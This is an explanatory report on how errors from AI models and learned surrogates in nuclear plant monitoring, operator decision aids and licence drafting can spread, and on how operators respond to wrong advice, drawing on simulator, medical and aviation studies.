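One popular method of on-line monitoring, auto-associative kernel regression, estimates current readings as a weighted average of past ones, with more weight on past moments that resemble the present. The estimate therefore cannot fall outside the range of the stored readings. Suppose a new fuel design raises the normal outlet temperature to 2 °C above anything in the stored history. The estimate will then be at least 2 °C too low, and a healthy sensor will appear to have drifted. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that researchers had validated on-line monitoring for plants at steady full output, but that the literature had little on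 plants that raise and lower their output to follow demand. A plant could switch to that mode without changing any equipment, and there would then be much less evidence that its monitoring model works under the new conditions.

Updating the model with recent data has two drawbacks. If a sensor was already drifting while the plant recorded the new data, the updated model will treat the drift as normal. Covering more operating conditions also makes the model accept a wider range of readings. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), which studies chemical plants, notes that a single model of normal behaviour has to accommodate every condition the plant has been in. A temperature that is normal at full power would then not raise an alarm at half power, where it might indicate a fault. The paper proposes judging readings against the plant's current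 operating condition, which requires software that identifies that condition correctly.

### A chain of models

So far the errors have stayed close to the sensors. In a system that advises operators, they can travel much further. NAMAC, short for Nearly Autonomous Management and Control, is a research system in which Lin and colleagues linked several models together. They tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small reactor in Idaho that used liquid sodium as its coolant. Two pumps drive the sodium through the core. In the test accident pump 1 slows down, and NAMAC recommends what to do with pump 2:

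1. A diagnosis network estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which the study assumes no sensor can measure, from three sodium temperatures.
2. A search lists the available actions, which differ in how fast pump 2 should run and at what fuel temperature it should speed up.
3. A prediction network takes the diagnosed temperature and its rate of change, and forecasts how hot the fuel would get under each action.
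4. A ranking step recommends the action with the largest margin to a safety limit, here 685 °C. If no action keeps the fuel below the limit, NAMAC recommends shutting the reactor down.
5. After the action, a discrepancy check compares the predicted fuel temperature with a new diagnosis and calls for a shutdown if they differ too much.

In the main demonstration, pump 1 fell to half speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds into the accident, NAMAC recommended immediately running pump 2 at 150% of its normal speed and predicted that the fuel would peak at 664.1 °C. The simulated fuel reached 655.5 °C with this action and would have reached 698.8 °C without it. The recommendation was good even though the diagnosis was off by up to 13 °C, partly because the predicted margin of 20.9 °C left room for errors.

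A larger error at the start could change the advice. Lin and colleagues rate the effect of diagnosis errors on the choice of actions as high, and rate the effect of prediction errors on the final ranking the same way. They also tested NAMAC on accidents unlike those in its training data. NAMAC was always right about whether the fuel would stay below the limit when pump 1 slowed at the same rate as in training, but when the pump slowed faster, it predicted a safe outcome in a significant share of the unsafe cases. The researchers had switched off the discrepancy check for these tests and expect it to catch such cases.

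There is a gap in that check, because it reuses the diagnosis network. Let *T* be the true fuel temperature after the action, *e<sub>D</sub>* the error of the diagnosis and *e<sub>P</sub>* the error that the prediction network adds. If the diagnosis error stays constant and the prediction carries all of it forward, the check measures

$$|(T + e_D + e_P) - (T + e_D)| = |e_P|$$

If the diagnosis were always 15 °C too low, the forecast would be 15 °C too low as well, and a check that compares the two would miss the error. In practice the errors would rarely cancel exactly, because diagnosis errors vary during an accident. The check can still catch bad predictions, which seem to be the main problem in the fast accidents. To catch diagnosis errors, it would need a separate source of information, such as a second method that uses different sensors.

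The tests also left out most of the faults described above. The study assumed negligible sensor errors and no delay in detecting the accident, and the researchers paused the simulator while NAMAC computed its advice. The same computer code generated the training data and simulated the plant. Lin and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the errors of the learned components, so the results for familiar accidents are close to a best case.

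### Filtering out unsupported predictions

One way to keep a fault from spreading is to stop a doubtful diagnosis before anything else uses it. At Idaho National Laboratory, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*) tested a filter called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation) on a diagnosis network for NAMAC. The network estimates the fuel temperature from the total sodium flow through the core and the sodium temperature above it. It was trained on 125 simulated loss-of-flow transients. The main test used 255 new but similar transients with 2,000 time steps each, which gave 510,000 predictions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature.

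Without the filter, about 80,000 predictions (16%) were outside this tolerance. The study focused on the filter and did not try to optimize the network, so a better network might have an error rate well below 16%. Flow and sodium temperature covered the same ranges in the test as in training, so a simple check that each reading was within its training range would have rejected none of these errors.

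DARE compares each new case with individual points in the training data. It looks at the two inputs and also at the network's prediction. With the settings of the main test, the similarity between a new case and a training point works out as

$$K = 0.2^{\,d}, \qquad d = \frac{\sqrt{(\Delta F)^2 + (\Delta T_{\text{sodium}})^2 + (\Delta T_{\text{fuel}})^2}}{10}$$

where Δ*F* is the difference in flow in kilograms per second and the other two are differences in °C. An identical case scores 1, and a difference of 10 °C in one temperature lowers the score to 0.2. DARE averages the score over three nearby training points and rejects the prediction if the result is below 0.5. (In general it also multiplies by the network's accuracy in training, which the test set to 1.)

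Including the prediction in the score makes a large difference. Many training points have a flow of 350 kg/s and a sodium temperature of 520 °C, so the inputs alone look familiar. But no training point combines those inputs with a fuel temperature of 690 °C, so if the network predicts that temperature, the score falls to zero.

On the 255 similar transients, DARE rejected every wrong prediction. This is partly expected, because where training points lie close to the new inputs and have nearly the right fuel temperature, a prediction more than 10 °C off can score only about 0.2 or less. In effect, DARE looks up similar cases and checks the network's prediction against their known fuel temperatures. That works well with two inputs and dense data. With 41 inputs, as in one of the accident diagnosis models described earlier, training points would be much further apart. Shorthill and colleagues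 list such cases as future work.

The filter also rejected 10.8% of the correct predictions, and in total it withheld about a quarter of the network's output. In one transient that the report shows in detail, the bad predictions fell mainly between 25 and 75 seconds. Operators would have had no estimate for much of that time, and tests of the filter alone don't show how they would respond.

Someone has to choose how much distance to allow. Stricter settings, with a quarter of the distances allowed above, rejected 31.5% of the correct predictions in one similar transient, compared with 9.8% for the main settings. The researchers also ran an automatic search for distances that would accept no wrong predictions on the training data while rejecting as few correct ones as possible. On the similar test set, these settings rejected 6.8% of the correct predictions but accepted roughly 500 wrong ones.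 (A table in the report gives 2% of accepted predictions as wrong, which would be closer to 8,000, so the true number is unclear.) The search had left no safety margin on the training data, and Shorthill and colleagues recommend stricter distances than it suggests.

They also tested hotter and colder transients, but the report's tables give conflicting counts for these, so it is hard to tell how well DARE works outside the range of the training data.

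In a separate test of sensor drift, the researchers made the reading for the sodium temperature above the core rise by 0.1 °C a second, first in steady operation and then during a loss of flow. In both cases DARE rejected every prediction that the drift had pushed out of tolerance. During the loss of flow, these were 1,310 of about 2,000 predictions. DARE also rejected 376 correct predictions and accepted the other 315, so the network gave usable output about 16% of the time.

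Real sensors drift over months, but the speed should not matter here, because the network and the filter both treat each moment separately. The direction might matter, because a downward drift would make the fuel look cooler than it is. The report describes only upward drift, in one sensor at a time, which errs on the side of caution by making the fuel look hotter. A false reading could also match some other state in the training data. The network would then give the correct answer for that state instead of the plant's actual state, and DARE would find training points that support it.

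### When a model's output becomes its next input

The diagnosis network in the DARE test starts afresh at every time step, so a mistake at one moment does not affect the next. Forecasting models often do not start afresh, so a mistake can carry over to later steps. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, the study of cooling water accidents from the previous section, trained a surrogate to follow an accident for 72 hours. The data came from 11,000 runs of MAAP, a simulation code for severe accidents. The researchers held back 1,100 complete runs for testing, which avoids test leakage.

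The surrogate predicts ten quantities, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels. The main version starts from MAAP's values for the first two and a quarter hours and predicts the state 15 minutes ahead. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, for 279 steps. After the first ten steps, every pressure, temperature and water level it uses is its own prediction. The average error grew from 0.16% of each quantity's range at the first step to 8.3% at the last.

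A simple formula shows why some forecasts stay accurate while others do not. Suppose each step adds a new error ε and passes on a share *a* of the error it received. After *n* steps the total is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - a^n}{1 - a}$$

or simply *n*ε if *a* is 1. Take ε = 0.1% as an illustration. If each step passes on 90% of the old error, the total never exceeds 1%. If each step passes on all of it, the total reaches 27.9% after 279 steps. Testing one step at a time measures ε and gives no information about *a*.

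The researchers first trained the surrogate in the usual way, always giving it correct past values. The version with 5-minute steps had the smallest one-step errors but did badly over the full 72 hours. In 29.4% of the test accidents, it did worse than a constant forecast of each quantity's average over the accident, which the study counts as a failure. The version with 15-minute steps failed in 9.7%. A developer who chose between versions by one-step error would therefore have selected the one that failed most often over the full period.

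Training can reduce the build-up of errors. In a second round of training, the researchers sometimes replaced the latest correct values with the surrogate's own prediction, so it learned to work from slightly wrong inputs. Failures with 15-minute steps fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, and the average error over the forecast fell by 38%. Some other training settings also changed, so this method may not account for all of the gain. Repeating the training from different random starts gave between 30 and 53 failures in the 1,100 test accidents.

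As with DARE, distance from the training data helps identify bad forecasts. The researchers measured how far each forecast strayed, on average, from the states in the training data, accounting for how the ten quantities normally vary together. This score can be calculated without a MAAP run for comparison. Forecasts further from the training data tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical order). The score separated failures from the other forecasts with an AUROC of 0.895.

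The researchers then set a threshold using half of the test accidents and applied it to the other 550. It accepted 202 forecasts and sent the remaining 348, including all 18 failures, to MAAP for a full simulation. This is a good result, but 63% of the accidents still needed the slow code. It may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had compared several thresholds on the same accidents before choosing this one.

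An accepted forecast can still be seriously wrong. The study also checked the temperature of the coolant leaving the core, which indicates how badly the fuel is overheating. A forecast failed this check if its peak was more than 100 °C off, if it reached 1,204 °C more than an hour too early or too late, or if only one of the forecast and the MAAP run reached that temperature. On average over four training runs, 8.8% of the accepted forecasts failed. The distance score did little to identify them (AUROC 0.579). One likely reason is that the score averages over the whole accident, so a short but serious mistake hardly changes it. A forecast can also stay close to familiar states and still be wrong.

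All of these results assume correct information about equipment. The surrogate received the true times at which pumps stopped and operators took action, which nobody would know in advance during a real accident. When the researchers froze these on/off inputs at their starting values, the forecasts became useless. The first-round surrogate's median score fell from 0.90 to −4.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant forecast. A broken data link that kept sending old pump statuses could have a similar effect. The researchers recommend the surrogate for sorting accident scenarios offline and say it is not a tool for real-time decision support.

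## How does wrong advice change what operators do?

The harm a wrong output does depends on how people respond to it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators acted on misleading information. That accident involved no AI, but it is well documented and shows how a wrong indication can fit into a consistent but mistaken picture of the plant.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a pressurised water reactor. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with water under a cushion of steam, kept the pressure in the reactor circuit steady. A relief valve on the tank could let steam out if the pressure rose too far, and a block valve could close the same path. The table summarises the key events of the first 142 minutes of the accident, as given in *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020).

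| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | The main feedwater pumps stop. Auxiliary pumps start, but closed valves block their flow. | Operators do not notice the closed valves. |
| 7–11 s | Pressure rises, the relief valve opens and the reactor shuts down. Pressure then falls, but the valve sticks open. | The indicator suggests that the valve has closed. |
| 2 min | High-pressure injection starts automatically and adds water. | The water level in the pressuriser rises. |
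| 4 min 39 s | Coolant keeps escaping. | Operators throttle the injection. |
| 8 min 19 s | Auxiliary feedwater reaches the steam generators. | Operators open the closed valves. |
| 73 and 101 min | Pumped flow through the core stops. | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, one loop at a time. |
| 142 min | The leak stops. | Operators close the block valve. |

The relief valve's indicator light responded to the current in the valve's solenoid, the magnet that operates it. When the current stopped, the light showed that the valve was no longer open, although it had stuck open. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes in its summary of the accident that a command to close is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position. The light's design was a latent fault that made no difference as long as the valve moved as commanded. A learned estimate can have the same weakness. For instance,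 the NAMAC network that infers fuel temperature from sodium temperatures is right only while the usual relationship between them holds.

The pressuriser level misled the operators too. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed how much water was in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser. But the leak had lowered the pressure so far that water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser until its level went off the scale. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the injection of water. This would have made sense if the reactor had been overfilled, but it was already losing water, and with less coming in, the core overheated and partly melted.

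However, the pressure kept falling while the level rose, which is hard to explain by overfilling. An alarm also indicated high water in the containment sump, where leaking water would collect, but Hanna and colleagues report that the operators did not notice it among the many other alarms.

The misleading light was only one cause. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six potential human, design and mechanical failures, and IChemE adds poorly prioritised alarms and inadequate emergency training. A single accident with so many causes cannot show how often a misleading indication would lead a crew to make an error. Measuring that requires experiments in which researchers control whether the information is right.

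### Omission and commission

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of checking other evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) divides it into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

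An engineer makes an error of omission when a monitoring tool does not flag a worn pump and the engineer therefore never looks at its vibration readings. A crew makes an error of commission when it accepts a diagnosis aid's report of a steam line break although radiation in the steam circuit points to a ruptured tube. Three Mile Island fits omission better, because the indicator light gave operators no reason to close the block valve, and they left it open for over two hours. They also throttled the injection, but no system had advised them to.

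"Omission" and "commission" have another meaning in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a task. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines an omission as failing to perform a required action and a commission as performing a wrong or unnecessary one. A crew that leaves a pump off because an aid wrongly advised waiting therefore makes an error of commission in the earlier sense and an error of omission in this one. The rest of this section uses the earlier sense unless otherwise noted.

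Operators are sometimes right to follow an aid against other evidence. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time, and an alarm goes off that is 50 times as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the aid is right fall from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so its diagnosis is still the better guess. But with a one-in-three chance of a leak, throttling the injection is far too risky. Operators need to weigh the consequences as well as the odds, and an aid that displays only its top diagnosis does not help them do so.

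Effort also affects whether people correct wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Checking a diagnosis in a control room can also take extra work, such as phoning someone to go and look at a valve.

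### Experiments in medicine and aviation

One of the clearest tests of how wrong advice affects decisions comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

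| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no good reason to rely on one.

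When neither came with explanations, the harm from biased advice was about four times the benefit from standard advice. Gains and losses would cancel if about one case in five received biased advice, because 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%. This figure is rough because the standard model was presumably sometimes wrong. It also treats all mistakes as equal, whereas at a plant one missed accident could outweigh many small improvements.

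Other medical studies found harm of a similar size. Stein reports that in controlled studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after receiving automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In one study of heart traces, residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system with deliberately wrong outputs.

Pilots are closer to nuclear operators in that they hold licences, work with checklists and train in simulators. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested aids for choosing an airport after a flight has to divert. In one scenario, the aid recommended Hanover, which the company also preferred but which was running out of capacity. Pilots could find this out by asking air traffic control. Without AI, 1 of 8 pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With three versions of the aid, 6, 4 and 3 of 8 did. The researchers' one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.02,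 0.14 and 0.28, so only the first difference is clearly more than chance. The differences between versions suggest that the aid's design may matter, but the groups are too small to be sure.

Pilots may also misjudge how they would react. Stein describes simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine on the basis of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Surveys that ask operators whether they would follow wrong advice may therefore be unreliable.

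People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to a wrong answer when a decision aid advised it in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. This experiment and the others in this section where researchers supplied wrong advice covered only errors of commission, so they give little indication of how people respond when an aid fails to raise an alert.

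### Experiments in nuclear simulators

Most nuclear studies have tested whether an aid helps, not what happens when it is wrong. One of the better-known studies, by Hsieh and colleagues, tested an aid for choosing the right procedure in an abnormal situation. According to *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had to pass qualification tests first. With the aid, they decided 25% faster and their accuracy rose by 18%.

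These figures compare having the aid with not having it. If the aid was right in nearly all the test cases, the figures are close to the effect of correct advice. If it was sometimes wrong, they average those cases with the rest, so the effect of wrong advice can't be seen separately. Graduate students may also gain more from the aid than experienced operators, who need less help choosing a procedure.

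Abbas and colleagues ran an experiment with 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, again comparing people with and without an aid. The aid recommended actions using an expert-built model of the process combined with a learned component. It seems to have reduced perceived workload and improved participants' awareness of the situation.

Older nuclear experiments used aids built on explicit rules or other coded knowledge. In 1991 the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested DISKET, a diagnostic program from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, with operators on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that their diagnoses improved. Operators with DISKET searched directly and narrowly, while those without it searched much more broadly. A narrow search saves time when the aid is right,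 but it probably also means that operators see less of the evidence that would reveal a mistake by the aid.

Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, found that operators with a diagnosis aid did better on faults with several causes and on faults they had not practised in training. Without an aid, operators are likely to struggle most with these faults. But if part of the aid is learned from data, a fault that operators have not practised may also be missing from that data, so the aid could be weakest on the faults where operators most need help.

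The closest test of misleading information gave operators false displays instead of false advice. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, studied one crew of two licensed operators on a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. In four runs, coolant was leaking but manipulated displays made conditions look normal. In two of these, a relief valve had stuck open, as at Three Mile Island.

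The core had enough cooling in every run, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that false displays would make the plant less safe. The operators noticed inconsistent readings and joked after one scenario that it could be a cyber-attack. They said they had relied heavily on procedures and that their job was to stabilise the plant before diagnosing it. Automatic safety systems also helped, and slides on the study by Adams (2019) add that these systems sometimes acted before the operators did.

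The result is encouraging, but one crew is weak evidence about crews in general. Even if the four runs counted as independent trials, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. The operators also switched partway through the study from diagnosing problems to simply following procedures. On the other hand, they had no third crew member and no colleagues out in the plant to ask, who would normally make false readings easier to spot.

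### Reasons to expect more from licensed crews

Operators also make mistakes without an aid. Hanna and colleagues cite an estimate that human error causes 80% of incidents at nuclear plants, although Xiao and colleagues warn that incidents blamed on human error often involve deeper problems in how a system works. An aid therefore does not need to be perfect to improve safety, and refusing to use a good one means giving up that improvement.

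Conditions in the medical trial also differed greatly from those in a nuclear control room. Participants answered a survey about written cases, with nobody to consult and no patient at risk. In a nuclear crew, a supervisor selects the procedures and operators check the plant's response. The crew has alarms, several displays of related quantities and people who can inspect equipment. Each operator holds a personal licence, and Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds. The NRC has also seen major changes in operator training and in the design of control rooms for human use since Three Mile Island.

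Emergency procedures probably offer the most protection. Before the Three Mile Island accident, operators typically had to identify an event and then follow the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. Modern procedures for the first response to an emergency rely on *symptoms*, meaning measured conditions such as pressure, temperature and water level. One important symptom is the subcooling margin, which is how far the water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. If this margin is too small, operators must keep injecting water, whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island, such a rule would have required operators to leave the injection on even though they believed the relief valve had closed. The rule would also still apply if an aid misdiagnosed the leak.

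These protections are weaker before a disturbance becomes an emergency, when operators use abnormal operating procedures, many of which apply to a particular event. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that large plants have so many of these procedures that choosing the right one is hard. To help operators choose, they propose a display that shows several possible diagnoses with the model's confidence in each, and compares plant readings with the conditions for starting each procedure. This would make wrong advice easier to question, but Cho and Lee present only a design and have not tested it with operators.

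If an aid suggests the wrong abnormal procedure, the most likely results are lost time and an avoidable shutdown, because automatic protection and the emergency procedures remain as backups. The danger would be greater if the aid and the operators checking it both used the same faulty sensor, or if an estimate from a trained model replaced a reading that an emergency procedure relies on.

Cross-checking has limits as well. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag, possibly because each member assumes someone else has checked. Procedures also do not cover every combination of failures. In *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, Andersen (2018) re-analysed a simulator study of five licensed crews whose procedures were insufficient for the situation,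 to examine whether the procedures themselves could bias decisions. A crew without a suitable procedure has more reason to turn to an aid, but the aid's developers may not have foreseen the situation either.

It seems likely, then, that wrong advice would do less harm in a control room than in the medical trial, at least in an emergency that the procedures cover. But no experiment has measured the difference, and one feature of plants works the other way. The clinicians saw six cases with AI, whereas a crew might receive right advice for years before the first serious mistake. Stein describes how such a record can teach people that checking is unnecessary. (The same habit can develop in slow document review, which the next section covers.)

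### The error probability that analysts need

A probabilistic risk assessment includes operators through *human error probabilities*. Each is the probability that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions, such as starting injection within 20 minutes. When a plant adds an aid, analysts need three versions of this number for the same task: *h*<sub>0</sub> without an aid, *h<sub>R</sub>* with right advice and *h<sub>W</sub>* with wrong advice. If the aid is wrong in a share *q* of the cases where the task arises, the overall probability of failure is

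$$h = (1-q)\,h_R + q\,h_W$$

and the aid reduces failures as long as

$$q < \frac{h_0 - h_R}{h_W - h_R}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that operators fail 10% of the time without the aid and 5% of the time when its advice is right. If they fail 20% of the time when its advice is wrong, the aid reduces failures as long as it is wrong in fewer than one case in three. If they fail 90% of the time when its advice is wrong, that limit drops to about one case in 17. An aid that is wrong in one case in ten would therefore reduce failures under the first assumption and increase them under the second.

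A missed alert counts as wrong advice, so it belongs under *h<sub>W</sub>*. Using *h*<sub>0</sub> would assume that operators behave as they would without the aid, but they may have stopped looking for problems themselves because it usually warns them.

The three probabilities also have to describe equally difficult situations. An aid is more likely to be wrong in unusual events, where operators would do worse even without it. If analysts take *h*<sub>0</sub> from routine exercises and *h<sub>W</sub>* from unusual accidents, they will blame the aid for failures that would have happened anyway.

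Failures by different people can also be linked. Hamza explains in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024) that treating human failures as independent can produce unrealistically small probabilities. If an operator and a supervisor each miss a problem 10% of the time, independence would mean that both miss it 1% of the time. In the "high dependence" category of THERP, a long-established method of human reliability analysis, the second person's probability of missing it rises to (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% once the first has missed it, so both would miss it 5.5% of the time. Two people who read the same wrong diagnosis could plausibly be in this category. Hamza also lists errors of commission, meaning wrong actions, among the limitations of his framework, and wrong advice could cause such errors.

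Simulator studies can give some idea of *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h<sub>R</sub>*. None of the nuclear experiments above provides a usable number for *h<sub>W</sub>*, because none reports how often licensed crews followed deliberately wrong advice. Good data are scarce across human reliability analysis, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but there are almost none for *h<sub>W</sub>*.

Measuring how often crews follow wrong advice would take a fairly large study. If they followed it 30% of the time, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 independent trials, and repeated runs with the same crew are not fully independent. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a medical experiment whose design nuclear researchers could borrow. Intensive-care doctors examined six simulated patients, with a researcher playing the nurse, and received both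 safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The nuclear field can run realistic studies too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews, which tested the effect of making automation's activity visible.

Without such trials, analysts have to choose *h<sub>W</sub>* by judgement. A cautious analyst would repeat the calculation with values up to 1, at which the crew always fails when the aid is wrong.

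## How can an error made in design or licensing last into operation?

Operators can check a decision aid's advice against alarms, readings and procedures. These checks may not reveal an error made at the design stage, because the alarm settings and procedures can come from the same faulty calculation.

The effects of a design decision can take decades to appear. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) give the example of Fukushima Daiichi, where engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency diesel generators before construction began. Both choices made the 2011 accident more severe. AI played no part in them, but Verma and Williams argue that careless decisions about AI in design and regulation today could also contribute to accidents long afterwards.

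### From a calculation to an alarm setting

Designers start from a physical limit. For the metal tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, US rules set a maximum of 1,204 °C in a loss-of-coolant accident. Engineers calculate how hot the cladding would get, assuming a certain reactor power and emergency pump flow, and put the result in a safety analysis. The regulator reviews the analysis and grants a licence on the condition that the plant stays within those assumptions. In the United States the licence includes *technical specifications*, which list operating limits, settings for the protection system and tests the plant must perform. Plant staff then write procedures and set alarms to match.

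After licensing, most checks compare the plant with the numbers in the licence and assume those numbers are right. Suppose the safety analysis lists the required flow from an emergency pump as 100 litres a second, but the core would need 120 (illustrative figures). Technicians test the pump against 100, so a pump that delivers 110 passes every test for as long as the plant runs. The mistake is a latent fault, which normal operation doesn't reveal because the plant doesn't need the pump then.

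### When a surrogate chooses the worst case

Licence calculations normally use an established simulation code, so a surrogate's numbers may never appear in the application. But designers can use a surrogate to choose which cases to run through the slower code, so an error in the surrogate can still affect the application.

Suppose they use a surrogate model to estimate the peak cladding temperature for 10,000 combinations of break size, break position and reactor state. They allow 50 °C for the surrogate's error because it never exceeded that in testing. The table shows two of the cases. All figures in this example except the 1,204 °C limit are illustrative.

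| Case | Surrogate's estimate | Estimate plus allowance | What the full code would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large break | 1,140 °C | 1,190 °C | 1,135 °C |
| B: smaller break | 1,110 °C | 1,160 °C | 1,260 °C |

The surrogate's prediction for case B is 150 °C too low, three times the allowance, perhaps because few of its training runs had a break of that size. The engineers run the full code on case A, which looks worse. The result is within 5 °C of the surrogate's prediction, so the surrogate looks trustworthy and nobody runs the code on case B. The safety analysis then presents case A as the worst case and concludes that the cladding stays below 1,204 °C.

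This analysis assumes that the hottest spot in the core produces at most 2.5 times the average power, so 2.5 becomes the licence limit. Staff set an alarm at 2.45 and regularly check the measured value against 2.5. As a rough guide to what the limit should have been, assume the cladding starts at 300 °C and heats up in proportion to this factor. Case B then stays within 1,204 °C only if the factor is at most

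$$2.5 \times \frac{1204 - 300}{1260 - 300} \approx 2.35$$

A core at 2.4 is over the correct limit, but the alarm does not sound and the regular check finds nothing wrong.

The regulator could still find the error if it runs its own calculations, and engineers could find it when they repeat the analysis for a change of fuel, but only if they include case B. Running the full code on randomly chosen cases would also help. If 1% of the combinations had errors this large, 100 random runs would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one of them. Checking only the cases furthest from the training data may not be enough. In the study of cooling water accidents described earlier, distance from the training data was little help in identifying the forecasts with badly wrong peak temperatures.

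Exceeding the limit would not necessarily melt the core either, because the limit includes a safety margin and accident analyses usually use pessimistic assumptions. The error still reduces that margin without anyone knowing.

### A licence application in a day

AI can also help with the next step, writing the application. In the 208-page demonstration mentioned in the first section, Everstar's tool Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis into sections equivalent to an NRC licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks (Department of Energy, 2026). The analysis covered a generic high-temperature gas-cooled reactor design from the Department's National Reactor Innovation Center.

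An expert then checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The Department says the output showed quality, rigour and depth, and that the tool flagged gaps in its own information. The Department does not say how many errors the expert found or how long the check took. The comparison between the tool's single day and the team's four to six weeks may therefore be uneven if only the team's time includes checking.

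Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the text was chapter 5 of an application, and quotes the expert as saying it was "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first version of a document, so the expert was calling the text a good starting point but not saying it was ready to submit. Even a perfect conversion would copy any wrong temperature in the original analysis.

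A separate trial at Idaho National Laboratory gives a better idea of what can go wrong. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) describes how a Microsoft tool running on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, drafted one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter covered a generic gas-cooled reactor inside a test facility that reuses the containment of EBR-II, the sodium-cooled reactor from the NAMAC study.

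The design document for the facility limits leakage from the containment to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second in a pressure test. In a section that the researchers examined closely, the tool gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the source documents. If nobody had noticed and the figure had become the test criterion, a containment that leaked 8,000 would have passed when it should have failed. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the right limit when the researchers used the same prompt format, so such mistakes may become rarer, but one section from each model is too little to estimate an error rate.

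Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter and found further mistakes. The chapter described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which are not safety features of this design. It also gave a thermal output of 600 megawatts, although the facility can only take reactors of up to 20 megawatts. An expert is likely to notice that error straight away, but 10,500 is a plausible leak limit, so finding that mistake requires checking the figure against the design document.

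Some errors could carry over into later calculations. When the researchers let the tool draw on loosely related passages, its text mentioned spare equipment that had no clear basis in the documents. If a risk analyst included a nonexistent spare pump in the analysis and assumed that it fails independently once in 100 demands, the calculated frequency of the accidents it should prevent would be 100 times too low.

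The reviewers estimated that the draft would still save about half the writing time, but nobody timed the work, and the chapter needed substantial correction. The tool was an early version, however. Its feature for checking whole documents was not working, and it could not read tables or images, which contained many of the reactor's parameters.

### Is writing a safety case part of the safety work?

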